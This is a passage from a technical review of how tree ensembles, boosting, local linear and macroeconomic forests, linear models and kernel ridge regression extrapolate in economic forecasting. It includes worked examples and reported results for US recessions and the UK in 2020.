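Boosting adds trees together, and a sum does not have the same limit as an average. The forecast after $M$ trees is

$$F_M(x)=\bar y+\eta\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m(x)$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean of the past outcomes, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $f_m$ is the $m$-th tree. Each leaf holds a mean of the errors left so far, which can be negative, and several negative corrections can apply to the same case.

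Take two yes/no indicators, falling exports and tightening credit. In the past, growth was 10% when neither applied, 8% when only exports fell and 8% when only credit tightened, with equally many quarters of each kind. Both have never happened together. With trees of a single split and a learning rate of 1, the forecasts develop as follows:

| Trees added | Neither | Exports fall | Credit tightens | Both (never seen) |
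|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.67 | 8.67 | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| First (splits on exports) | 9.00 | 8.00 | 9.00 | 8.00 |
| Second (credit) | 9.50 | 8.50 | 8.00 | 7.00 |
| Third (exports) | 9.75 | 8.00 | 8.25 | 6.50 |
| Fourth (credit) | 9.88 | 8.13 | 8.00 | 6.25 |
| Many | 10.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |

After the first tree, the forecast for quarters with tight credit is one point too high, so the second tree subtracts one point whenever credit tightens. It also does so in the unseen case, where the first tree has already lowered the forecast because of exports. The forecast ends at 6%, two points below anything in the data, whereas a forest's forecast could not go below 8%. But 8% may be closer if tight credit reduces growth mainly by reducing exports, because the two effects then overlap.

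Boosted trees still do not extrapolate as a straight line does. Every tree is constant beyond its outermost threshold, so their sum is constant there too, and an export collapse of 40% gives the same forecast as one of 10% if no threshold separates them. The trees also need to be small for the forecast to go outside the range of past data. With two splits per tree, the first tree fits all three observed combinations exactly and puts the unseen quarter in a leaf with a mean of 8%.

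In their UK study, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues state that neither random forests nor boosted trees can predict values outside the range of the training data, because both average over subsamples. This holds exactly for a single tree or a forest, but boosting adds up averages of errors, so its predictions can leave that range. *ForeCal* (2024), a paper on correcting neural networks' probabilities, makes the same distinction. *Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021) gives the general rule that a forest's output stays within the range of whatever it was trained on, which in boosting is the remaining errors rather than the outcomes. The UK study allowed trees up to ten levels deep, so the limit was probably a good approximation for its boosted trees.

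### Why the limit can be useful

*ForeCal* uses a forest because a forest cannot predict values outside the range of its training data, and a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. In economic forecasting, this limit guards against absurd numbers, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose a linear model forecasts growth as 5 plus half the growth of industrial output. If output is 40% higher than a year earlier, when a lockdown had closed factories, the linear model forecasts growth of 25%. A forest trained on the seven quarters above cannot forecast more than 11%.

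Averaging many trees also limits overfitting. A single tree with one case in each leaf reproduces its training data exactly. In a forest, each tree's resample omits any given quarter a little over a third of the time, so the forest's fitted value for that quarter averages its outcome with those of other quarters. *Randomization as Regularization* (2019) uses this argument to show that a regression forest almost certainly does not reproduce its training data.

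Forests therefore need little tuning. Goulet Coulombe (2019), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, varied the share of indicators available at each split from 10% to 50% and found that accuracy barely changed for any US series or horizon he tested. The fixes described below add a linear component to the trees and are meant to keep this stability.

### Local linear forests

When today's indicators are more extreme than almost all past ones, the cases in the same leaf all lie on one side of today's case, and their mean is biased towards the centre of the data. Friedberg and colleagues correct for this by fitting a line through those neighbours. They take the forest weights $\alpha_i$ and solve a weighted ridge regression:

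$$\min_{\mu,\,\theta}\;\sum_i\alpha_i(x_0)\big(y_i-\mu-(x_i-x_0)\theta\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The slope $\theta$ captures the local trend, and the forecast $\mu$ is the height of the line at today's indicators. A very large penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the slope to zero, which gives the ordinary forest forecast.

In the seven-quarter example, suppose the forest gives equal weight to the three weakest quarters, when growth was 7.5, 8 and 8% and an indicator was 5, 6 and 6. The line through these points puts growth at 5 plus half the indicator. If the indicator is now 2.8, the line gives 6.4%, the outcome that the tree could not predict. A penalty that halves the slope raises the forecast to 7.12%.

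This forecast depends heavily on a few observations. Had growth in the weakest quarter been 7.8% instead of 7.5%, the unpenalised line would have given 7.36%, almost a full point more, while the plain average would have risen by only 0.1 points. The penalty is meant to limit this sensitivity, and Friedberg and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. They also fit a ridge regression within the group before each split and split on its errors, so that the trees don't spend splits on relationships that a line can describe.

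The experiments tested the method on data simulated from three known functions, with 5 or 20 indicators and 500 to 10,000 cases. Its RMSE was lower than the ordinary forest's in 17 of 18 settings, even for a step-like function included as a favourable example for forests. In the remaining setting its RMSE was 0.42, against 0.28 for the forest. The test cases came from the same range as the training data, so these are gains under ordinary conditions. The experiments also included no economic series, so they do not show how the method would do in a crisis.

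### Linear equations inside the leaves

Macroeconomic data add a difficulty, since there are often more indicators than observations, and a local regression on all of them would be hopeless. The macroeconomic random forest, which Goulet Coulombe developed, uses two sets of variables. A small set $X_t$, for example a constant, two lags of the target and two factors, enters a linear equation. A large set $S_t$ determines how the coefficients of that equation change:

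$$y_t=X_t\beta_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \beta_t=\mathcal F(S_t)$$

$\mathcal F$ is a forest. To choose each split, the algorithm fits a small ridge regression on either side of each candidate threshold and keeps the threshold with the smallest penalised errors. Every leaf contains an equation instead of a mean. The regressions also include the quarters just before and after each quarter in the leaf, with lower weights, so that the coefficients change smoothly over time. With only a constant in $X_t$ and no smoothing or penalty, the method is an ordinary forest.

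Since the equation is linear, the forecast has no fixed limit. For example, if a leaf of weak quarters has the equation 0.5 plus 0.9 times current growth, then current growth of 6.5% gives a forecast of 6.35%, even if no past outcome was below 7.5%. The equation also needs less data, because it can express the rule that next quarter's growth resembles this quarter's with one coefficient, while an ordinary forest needs many small steps to approximate it.

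The US test covers forecasts for 2003 to 2014, with a quarterly database of 248 series and an expanding window that starts in 1961. These are the RMSEs for the change in unemployment, divided by that of an autoregression with four lags:

| Quarters ahead | Ordinary forest | Forest with condensed lags | Linear factor model | Macroeconomic forest with factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
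| 2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.18 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.01 |

One quarter ahead, the macroeconomic forest forecast the steep rise in unemployment during the Great Recession almost exactly. Two quarters ahead, it predicted a serious downturn but greatly underestimated its size. The linear factor model responded similarly, but one or two quarters later. Goulet Coulombe attributes the difference to the second factor, which summarises forward-looking indicators such as interest-rate spreads and building permits. Its coefficient nearly doubles around recessions, including in 2008 in a model estimated only on data up to mid-2007. An ordinary regression uses one average coefficient, which is too large in calm times and too small before a recession.

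The gain is less certain than the table suggests. None of the macroeconomic forest's five figures differs significantly from the autoregression's at the 10% level, probably because the results depend so heavily on a single recession. The study's text reports an improvement of 25% to 30% at all horizons, but the table shows 28% at one quarter and none at eight. The ordinary forest in the second column, which has no linear equations, achieves about half of the one-quarter gain. Its inputs include factors and a summary of each indicator's last eight quarters.

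Unemployment rose by about 1.4 points in the first quarter of 2009, which was within the range of the training data because it had risen by about 1.7 points in the first quarter of 1975. Goulet Coulombe argues that an ordinary forest could hardly have forecast the 2009 rise because it cannot extrapolate, but the forecast did not strictly require extrapolation. The practical limit was probably averaging, since few past quarters had increases that large and most leaves would have mixed them with milder ones.

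For other series, the linear equation helped little or made forecasts worse. One quarter ahead, the macroeconomic forest with factors and the forest with condensed lags both had a relative error of 0.86 for GDP. The macroeconomic forest was worse for GDP two quarters ahead, at 0.97 against 0.91, and for inflation at every horizon. For the one-year interest rate one quarter ahead, its error was 29% above the autoregression's, while that of a version with only lags in the equation was 6% below. Goulet Coulombe argues that inflation and GDP growth had little persistence left in those years for the linear part to use, so a changing constant, which an ordinary forest provides, was enough.

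The study reports errors only for 2003-2014 as a whole, so it does not directly show how much accuracy the macroeconomic forest loses in calm quarters, but simulations give some idea. When the data came from a plain autoregression with no changes over time, the macroeconomic forest's RMSE was typically less than 10% above that of the true model, and the ordinary forest's was clearly higher. When the macroeconomic forest's linear part contained only random noise, the two forests performed about equally well. For the UK in 2020, some versions of the macroeconomic forest predicted values of hours worked outside the range of past data, which an ordinary forest cannot do.

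### Boosting with trees and straight lines

A macroeconomic forest requires the researcher to choose the linear variables in advance. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) removes this requirement by extending LightGBM, a widely used boosting program. At each step, the algorithm takes the current errors on a random part of the training data and fits a small tree to them and, separately, a straight line on the indicator most correlated with them. It then compares the two on the rest of the training data and adds only the better one, scaled down by the learning rate. A simpler version skips this comparison and adds one linear step after every block of trees, usually 5 to 20 of them. In both versions the forecast is the sum of a linear part and a tree part, and the linear part can extrapolate.

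The US tests cover two periods. The first, from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019, includes the financial crisis. The second ends in early 2025 and starts in 2022 for unemployment, GDP and industrial production and in 2021 for housing starts. The tests leave out 2020, so they do not show what the linear part would have done in the most extreme quarters. The RMSEs below are again relative to an autoregression:

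| | Plain boosting, 2007-19 | Competing steps, 2007-19 | Alternating steps, 2007-19 | Plain boosting, to 2025 | Competing steps, to 2025 | Alternating steps, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 quarter ahead | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Unemployment, 2 quarters | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 2.91 | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| GDP, 2 quarters | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
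| Industrial production, 1 quarter | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 1.69 |
| Housing starts, 1 quarter | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The largest gains in the first period are for unemployment, which has a nearly linear relationship with its own change last quarter and with new claims for unemployment benefit. For the second quarter of 2009, the alternating version forecast a rise of 0.98 points, and the actual rise was 1.03. The overall gain one quarter ahead falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, with t-statistics of about 1.9. Two quarters ahead, both versions forecast GDP less accurately than plain boosting and the autoregression. Recent data predict growth less well that far ahead, which leaves little for a linear step to capture.

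After the pandemic, the linear part made several forecasts worse. Production of nondurable materials had usually fallen before recessions, so when it weakened after the interest-rate rises of 2022, the linear part pointed to a recession that did not happen. Plain boosting, which has no linear part, also gave a false alarm. It forecast an even larger rise in unemployment, and its errors at one and two quarters were larger than those of both new versions. The exact ratios mean little because this period has only 13 quarters for unemployment and the autoregression itself did badly.

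In simulations with 250 observations, a linear relationship and a lot of noise, the competing version explained 27% of the variation in new data, compared with 32% for ordinary regression and 22% for plain boosting. When the true function consisted of steps and U-shaped curves, the linear steps did not make predictions worse. As with the local linear forests, the new cases came from the same range as the old ones, so these results apply only to ordinary conditions.

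On industrial production, the alternating version had a lower error than the competing version before 2020 (0.88 against 1.01) but a much higher one afterwards (1.69 against 0.97). One plausible reason is that the alternating version must add a linear step after every block of trees, while the competing version can leave it out when a tree does better. But the competing version chooses based on past data, in which the misleading indicators had been reliable, so it offers only limited protection when a relationship breaks down.

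## Linear and kernel models outside the range of past data

Linear models have no upper or lower limit on their forecasts, so in a crisis they can be much more or much less accurate than trees. Kernel ridge regression can resemble either, depending mainly on the width of its kernel.

### Linear forecasts grow with their inputs

A linear model multiplies each indicator by a fixed coefficient, however extreme the indicator is. Under the earlier rule that growth equals 5 plus half the growth of industrial output, a 24% fall in output gives a forecast of -7%, whereas the tree grown on seven quarters in the last section could not forecast below 7.83%. The linear forecast is much better if the old rule still holds, but otherwise its error grows in proportion to the shock. For the UK in 2020, for example, a linear model forecast a collapse in employment that did not happen.

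Data from calm years give little evidence on whether a rule holds that far out. Even if the true relationship is a straight line, its slope is uncertain, and that uncertainty matters more at a distance. For one indicator, the standard error of the fitted line is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1+z^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $n$ is the number of observations and $z$ is today's distance from the indicator's past average, in standard deviations. With 40 quarters and noise of 1 point, the standard error is 0.16 points at the average, 0.35 at two standard deviations and 1.6 at ten.

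The relationship may also be slightly curved. Suppose the true relationship is $y=x-0.05x^2$ and past values of $x$ lie between -2 and 2. Within that range, the line $y=x$ is never wrong by more than 0.2, which is hard to detect in noisy data, but at $x=-10$ it is wrong by 5. Ridge regression and the lasso reduce the slope, so they moderate extreme forecasts whether those are right or wrong, but neither limits how extreme a forecast can be.

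### When the average level shifts

Linear models can also fail when no input is extreme, because the average level of the series has changed. An autoregression with one lag, $y_t=c+\rho y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, has the long-run mean $\mu=c/(1-\rho)$. Its forecast $h$ periods ahead is

$$\hat y_{T+h}=\mu+\rho^h(y_T-\mu)$$

The gap between today's value and the mean therefore shrinks by the factor $\rho$ each period. If the mean moves to $\mu^*$ while the model keeps the old one, the outcome is on average $\mu^*+\rho^h(y_T-\mu^*)$. Subtracting the forecast gives the expected error:

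$$(1-\rho^h)(\mu^*-\mu)$$

Today's value has dropped out, so the expected error is the same every quarter until someone re-estimates the model. Let $\rho=0.8$ and let mean growth fall from 10% to 7%, roughly the size of China's slowdown between 2010 and 2014. Without noise, the one-quarter forecasts develop as follows:

| Quarter after the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 9.40 | 8.92 | 8.54 | 8.23 |
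| Autoregression's forecast | 10.00 | 9.52 | 9.14 | 8.83 |
| Its error | -0.60 | -0.60 | -0.60 | -0.60 |
| Error of a forecast of no change | -0.60 | -0.48 | -0.38 | -0.31 |

Every forecast is too high because the model predicts that growth will move back towards 10%. The expected error is -1.8 points four quarters ahead and -2.5 points eight quarters ahead. A no-change forecast doesn't assume a return to a mean, so its errors fade.

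In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) regard unexpected shifts of this kind as the main cause of forecast failure. A change in $\rho$ alone does much less damage, and it causes no systematic error if the mean stays at zero. Location shifts affect any model that pulls its forecasts towards a long-run level, which includes factor models according to the review *Forecasting* (2020).

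Re-estimation helps, sometimes for an unexpected reason. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted a one-lag autoregression to monthly UK GDP for 2019-2020, which includes the lockdowns, and forecast one month ahead from January 2021 to June 2022. The model fitted the past very badly but forecast well. Adding terms for the lockdown months made the fit good but the forecasts poor. The authors explain that a shift the model leaves out pushes the estimate of the lag coefficient $\rho$ towards 1, and with $\rho=1$ the forecast no longer returns to any mean. The extra terms removed this effect and treated the lockdowns as changes in level only, though the link from one month to the next may have changed too. Castle and colleagues therefore recommend letting $\rho$ change at the same dates as the level.

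### Intercept correction and its cost

Forecasters can also adjust the forecast directly. Intercept correction adds the model's latest one-step error, $e_T$, to the equation in every future period. For the autoregression, this changes the forecast to

$$\hat y_{T+h}+(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{h-1})\,e_T$$

After a shift, $e_T$ equals $(1-\rho)(\mu^*-\mu)$ plus the latest random shock. Multiplying the first term by the sum in brackets gives $(1-\rho^h)(\mu^*-\mu)$, the expected error above, so the correction removes the systematic error. But it also carries the random shock into the forecast, which doubles the variance of the errors one step ahead and more than doubles it further ahead.

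With the numbers above and random shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the RMSEs are:

| | No shift, 1 quarter ahead | Shift, 1 quarter ahead | No shift, 4 quarters ahead | Shift, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.93 |
| Latest error added | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Average of the last four errors added | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

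Correcting forecasts with the latest error improves accuracy modestly after a shift and reduces it substantially when there has been none. Averaging the last four errors works better in both cases, but the table's figures are for a shift at least four quarters old. One quarter after the shift, only one of the four errors reflects it, and the averaged correction has a one-quarter RMSE of 0.72.

Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested the method on UK earnings, retail prices and unemployment. Their model includes a long-run relationship between the three series, which they estimated on data for 1966-79. They then forecast 1980-93, after a recession and a change of economic policy. The alternative model uses growth rates only and has no long-run relationship. These are the errors for the level of earnings, in per cent, where a negative mean error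 is a forecast that was too high:

| | Mean error, 1 quarter | RMSE, 1 quarter | Mean error, 4 quarters | RMSE, 4 quarters | Mean error, 12 quarters | RMSE, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | -0.9 | 1.7 | -3.6 | 5.2 | -8.9 | 9.6 |
| Latest error added | -0.1 | 1.2 | -0.9 | 4.5 | -3.2 | 12.6 |
| Average of last four added | -0.2 | 1.1 | -1.3 | 3.2 | -4.1 | 9.0 |
| Growth rates only | -0.4 | 1.3 | -1.9 | 3.2 | -7.0 | 7.5 |

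The correction reduced the mean error at every horizon. Three years ahead, however, adding only the latest error made the forecasts so noisy that the RMSE was higher than without correction. The model in growth rates had the lowest RMSE at that horizon. The RMSEs are calculated from the means and standard deviations in the paper.

Another weakness of intercept correction in a crisis is that one quarter's error does not show whether the mean has shifted or the economy has had a one-off shock. If growth drops from 10% to 7% because of a one-off shock, the uncorrected forecast for the next quarter is 7.6% and the corrected one is 4.6%. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem by weighting the corrected and uncorrected forecasts according to their recent losses, so a harmful correction loses weight after it has made some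 forecasts worse.

The method also needs an error that has already occurred, so it cannot help in the first quarter of a crisis. For the inflation surge of 2021, *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) instead takes the correction from errors made in the 1970s. The forecaster must decide which past episode resembles the present one, and the paper describes its own choice of reference window as somewhat arbitrary.

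### How kernel ridge regression produces a forecast

Kernel ridge regression starts from the ordinary ridge solution. Let $Z$ be a table with one row per past date and one column per indicator, and let $y$ hold the outcomes. The ridge coefficients are

$$\hat\beta=(Z'Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z'y=Z'(ZZ'+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

The two forms are equal because $(Z'Z+\lambda I)Z'=Z'(ZZ'+\lambda I)$. Multiplying the second form by today's indicators $Z_t$ gives the forecast as a sum over past dates:

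$$\hat y_{t+h}=\sum_i\hat\alpha_i\langle Z_i,Z_t\rangle,\qquad \hat\alpha=(ZZ'+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

Here $\langle Z_i,Z_t\rangle$ is the sum, over all indicators, of each indicator's value at date $i$ times its value at date $t$. The indicators enter the formula only through these sums.

To let the forecast follow curves, a researcher could add squares and products of the indicators as new columns. That quickly becomes impractical. The UK study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues gives its kernel model 54 inputs, which have 1,485 squares and pairwise products, for fewer than 300 months of data. But the formula needs only the products between dates, and a kernel function $K$ gives those directly. For one indicator, for example, $(1+xx')^2$ equals $1+2xx'+x^2x'^2$, which is the product of the columns $(1,\sqrt2x,x^2)$ for the two dates. Replacing every product with the kernel gives

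$$\hat y_{t+h}=k_t'(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

where the matrix $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of past dates and $k_t$ those between today and each past date. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert Z_i-Z_t\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, corresponds to infinitely many columns.

### Whether a kernel model can extrapolate

The UK study lists kernel ridge regression among the methods that can extrapolate, unlike forests. An example with two past observations shows when that is true. Let the outcome be -1 at $x=-1$ and 1 at $x=1$, and let the penalty be close to zero. The two weights are then $-1/(1-q)$ and $1/(1-q)$, where $q=e^{-2/\sigma^2}$ is the similarity of the two points, and the forecast is

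$$\hat y(x)=\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2}-e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}}{1-e^{-2/\sigma^2}}=e^{-(x^2-1)/2\sigma^2}\;\frac{\sinh(x/\sigma^2)}{\sinh(1/\sigma^2)}$$

For a wide kernel, the ratio of the two hyperbolic sines is close to $x$, which is the straight line through the points. The exponential in front of it pulls the forecast towards zero, slowly if the kernel is wide and quickly if it is narrow. At $x=3$ and width 1, the first expression is $(0.1353-0.0003)/0.8647=0.16$. At width 10 it is $(0.9802-0.9231)/0.0198=2.88$. The forecasts further out are:

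| | $x=1$ | $x=3$ | $x=5$ | $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with one observation per leaf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 3 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 10 | 1 | 2.88 | 4.44 | 6.11 |
| Straight line | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Cubic polynomial kernel, $(1+xx')^3$ | 1 | 9 | 35 | 257.5 |

With width 1, the forecast never exceeds 1.03 and soon returns to zero. Zero is the average of the two outcomes here, and in practice it is also the historical average if the researcher first subtracts the mean from the outcomes. Far from the data, a narrow Gaussian kernel therefore gives a less extreme forecast than a tree, which keeps forecasting 1. With width 10, the model is almost linear at $x=3$, but its forecast peaks at 6.1 near $x=10$ and then falls to 0.34 at $x=30$. A Gaussian kernel can forecast values beyond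 the range of past outcomes, but only within a limited distance of the data.

The penalty also changes forecasts, most of all with wide kernels. With width 10, the two weights are about -50 and 50, so the forecast is a small difference between two large numbers. A penalty of 0.1 reduces the forecast at $x=3$ from 2.88 to 0.48, but with width 1 it reduces it only from 0.16 to 0.14.

The near-straight line at width 10 is an example of a general result. In *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit*, Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues (2022) proved that as a Gaussian kernel widens, Gaussian process regression turns into polynomial regression, with a degree that depends on the strength of the penalty. Gaussian process regression is a Bayesian method whose average forecast has the same formula as kernel ridge regression. Two points give a line, but with a weak penalty more points can give a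 curve. If the data were 1, 0 and 1 at $x=-1$, 0 and 1, a very wide kernel with a weak penalty would approach the parabola $x^2$, which gives a forecast of 9 at $x=3$. A very wide kernel is therefore not always a safe, nearly linear choice. The paper also shows that the width with the best cross-validation score can be very large, so this case can arise in practice.

Forecasts from polynomial kernels do not return to the average as inputs move further outside the range of past data. They grow without limit, and with a cubic kernel they soon become absurdly large, as the last row of the table shows.

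The forecast depends on the kernel's shape as well as its width. Matérn kernels are less smooth than the Gaussian. With width 10, the roughest of them gives a forecast of $e^{-(x-1)/10}$ beyond the last data point, which is 0.82 at $x=3$ and never exceeds 1. A smoother one (order 3/2) gives 2.21 at $x=3$.

### Theory and tests from 2026

Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, tested extrapolation on five physical systems, including a magnet and a fluid heated from below. They trained each model and chose its settings using only data from one side of a critical point, then measured its error on the other side. Polynomial regression and Gaussian processes had smaller errors than a neural network on four of the five. On one of those four, a model of an electron moving through a crystal, the squared error relative to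 the variance of the true values was 0.002 for the Gaussian process and 0.30 for the network.

The network was best on the heated fluid. Below the critical point, the temperature profile does not depend on the strength of the heating, and the network's forecasts also hardly changed outside the training range. It succeeded there much as a forest does when it keeps forecasting a past average and that average is right.

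Wei and colleagues also calculate, from the inputs alone, how much larger the squared error can be outside the training range than inside it. For training inputs spread evenly between -1 and 1 and a forecast at $x=3$, their formula gives a worst-case ratio of 28 for a straight line, 873 for a quadratic and about 28,700 for a cubic. An RMSE of 0.1 inside the range could therefore become an error of about 0.5, 3 or 17. These figures assume that the model's error is itself a line, a quadratic or a cubic. For polynomials, the bound grows as a power of the distance from the training range. For a fixed set of wave-shaped terms that approximates a Gaussian kernel, the bound must eventually stop growing because the waves have a fixed maximum height.

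This is encouraging for kernel methods, but the conditions were much easier than in economics. The physical systems follow smooth laws and have two inputs, and a simulation can supply thousands of measurements. Economic forecasters have a few hundred noisy observations and dozens of inputs, and the relationship between the inputs and the outcome may change in a crisis.

Gaussian processes also give a variance for each forecast, which could in principle help detect extrapolation. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that this variance is unreliable with the Gaussian kernel because it can be close to zero far from any data. In the two-point example, the variance at $x=3$ is 98% of its value without data if the width is 1, but only 0.3% if the width is 10. The wide kernel thus gives the forecast of 2.88 almost no uncertainty, although two points are no evidence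 that the line continues. Karvonen and Oates prove their strongest results for data without noise, so the problem should be milder for economic series, which are noisy. They recommend a Matérn kernel of order 3/2 or 5/2 as the default.

### Settings chosen in calm years

Researchers choose the width by cross-validation, which mostly compares widths on ordinary dates and so is a weak test of how they will do in a crisis. In the two-point example, the kernels with widths 3 and 10 forecast 0.52 and 0.50 at $x=0.5$, inside the range of the data, but 1.38 and 4.44 at $x=5$. A little noise in the calm data could determine which width is chosen. The crisis forecast would then be close to the average with the narrower kernel, or close to a linear model's with the wider one. K-fold cross-validation at least tests on old recessions, whereas a version that tests only on the most recent years may include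 none.

Having many inputs strengthens the pull towards the average. Suppose a model has 54 independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a kernel width of $\sqrt{54}$, about 7.3. Two ordinary dates then have a typical squared distance of 108 and a similarity of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. If every input is three standard deviations from its mean in a crisis, the typical squared distance to a past date is 540 and the similarity is $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. A width that works well in ordinary months therefore gives the crisis almost no similarity to any past date, and the forecast falls back towards the average.

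If the Chinese study's small published errors are right and include early 2020, its kernel models' forecasts cannot have fallen back to the average in that quarter. To avoid this, the models would have needed a wide Gaussian kernel or another type of kernel.

Instead of leaving this to cross-validation, a researcher can choose what the forecast returns to, usually by fitting a linear model first and applying the kernel to its errors. Far from the data, the kernel's part then fades to zero and leaves the linear forecast, which in the two-point example is 3 at $x=3$ for any kernel width. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) takes a related approach, fitting a separate Gaussian process in each leaf of a tree so that forecasts far from the data return to a level set for that leaf. Starting from a linear model makes sense if the old relationship is likely to survive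 the crisis. If the relationship breaks, the forecast error can grow without limit, as it can for any other linear model.

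## A crisis unlike the one in the training data: the United Kingdom in 2020

In 2020 some UK series fell much further than ever before, while others moved far less than expected from past data. Hours worked collapsed, and only forests with linear equations in their leaves beat an autoregression at forecasting them one month ahead. Employment and housing costs hardly fell, but many linear models forecast a crash in both.

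### Twelve targets and one past recession

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues forecast twelve monthly series: employment, unemployment, hours worked, industrial production, machinery production, retail trade, consumer prices, retail prices, housing costs, consumer credit, approvals for house purchases and manufacturers' producer prices. Their inputs are the 112 UK indicators described earlier and 19 US aggregates. The data start in January 1998. They forecast one, two and three months ahead, starting in January 2008 and ending between September and November 2020, depending on the series. Every month they re-estimated all models on an expanding window and chose the models' settings again. The models for 2008 therefore had ten years of data without a recession, while those for early 2020 had 22 years of data that included one recession.

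The benchmark is an autoregression, and the comparison includes 19 other models. Among them are a forecast of no change, a factor model, ridge, lasso, elastic net (which mixes the ridge and lasso penalties), kernel ridge regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. There are also four macroeconomic forests, which have a linear equation in each leaf. Two of these use only the target's own past values in the equation, and the other two add factors. Many models also have a second version that uses moving averages of each indicator over recent months.

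The study's error ratio is a model's mean squared error divided by the autoregression's, so values below 1 beat the benchmark. A ratio of 0.69 means an RMSE only 17% smaller. These are the best models one month ahead for the four series that the study examines closely:

| | Best model, 2008-19 | Best linear model in 2020, apart from the autoregression | Best nonlinear model in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
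| Hours worked | Neural network | Ridge with moving averages | Macroeconomic forest with factors |
| Employment | Ridge with moving averages | No change | Macroeconomic forest with factors |
| Housing costs | Lasso with moving averages | No change | Macroeconomic forest with own past values |
| Producer prices | Elastic net | Elastic net with moving averages | Random forest with moving averages |

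No model that led in 2008-19 was still the best in 2020. But the 2020 sample has only nine to eleven months, so one or two months can determine a ranking.

The published results also contain a mistake. For six targets, including hours and employment, the errors in the table for 2020 are identical to those in the table for 2011-2020. The repeated numbers probably belong to 2011-2020, because according to the text the no-change forecast was the best linear one for employment in 2020, but in the table ridge does better (1.08 against 1.40). The figures below for these six targets are therefore for 2011-2020.

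### Hours worked

Only the four macroeconomic forests beat the autoregression for hours one month ahead, with ratios between 0.69 and 0.78. The ratios for 2008-2020 are almost the same, which suggests that the few extreme months of 2020 dominate both samples.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues credit the forests' ability to extrapolate and their changing coefficients, which made them react sooner than the autoregression. The neural network can also extrapolate but hardly responded to the shock, which they attribute to its lack of an explicit linear part. The factor model and ridge regression can extrapolate because they are linear, yet they did worse still, so that ability was not enough.

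The result for hours does not carry over to other measures of activity. These are one-month ratios for 2011-2020:

| | Hours worked | Industrial production | Retail trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic forest, four factors | 0.69 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| Macroeconomic forest, six own lags | 0.78 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| Neural network | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 1.36 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
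| No change | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ridge | 1.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Factor model | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.22 |

For industrial production and retail trade, all four macroeconomic forests were less accurate than the autoregression, which was itself far less accurate than a no-change forecast. Even for hours, the forests' advantage disappeared beyond one month ahead. The forest with four factors had a ratio of 1.03 two months ahead and 2.58 three months ahead. None of the gains for hours is statistically significant at the 10% level.

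Kernel ridge regression has almost the same ratios as the no-change forecast in all three columns. This is probably because forecasts from a Gaussian kernel return to the historical average for inputs far from the training data, and average monthly growth is close to zero. If so, the kernel model did well on output and retail trade, and badly on hours, because it hardly reacted to the collapse.

### Employment and housing costs

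Employment barely fell in 2020 because the government paid much of the wages of workers sent home, who still counted as employed. Ridge with moving averages, the best model before 2020, forecast a collapse in employment. Its error ratios over 2011-2020 were 1.21, 1.44 and 1.90 at one, two and three months ahead. The best macroeconomic forest had a ratio of 0.95 at one month. Its coefficients had changed in earlier downturns: employment became more persistent, the constant fell, and the response to the main activity factor was weaker at first. The random forest with moving averages was best at two and three months, with ratios of 0.88 and 0.82, helped by the limited range of its forecasts.

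The reversal was far larger for housing costs, the housing component of the retail price index. The table shows Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' one-month ratios for housing costs and for producer prices:

| | 2008-19 | 2020 | 2008-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing costs: lasso with moving averages | 0.32 | 17.37 | 0.41 |
| Housing costs: macroeconomic forest, six own lags | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.21 |
| Producer prices: elastic net | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
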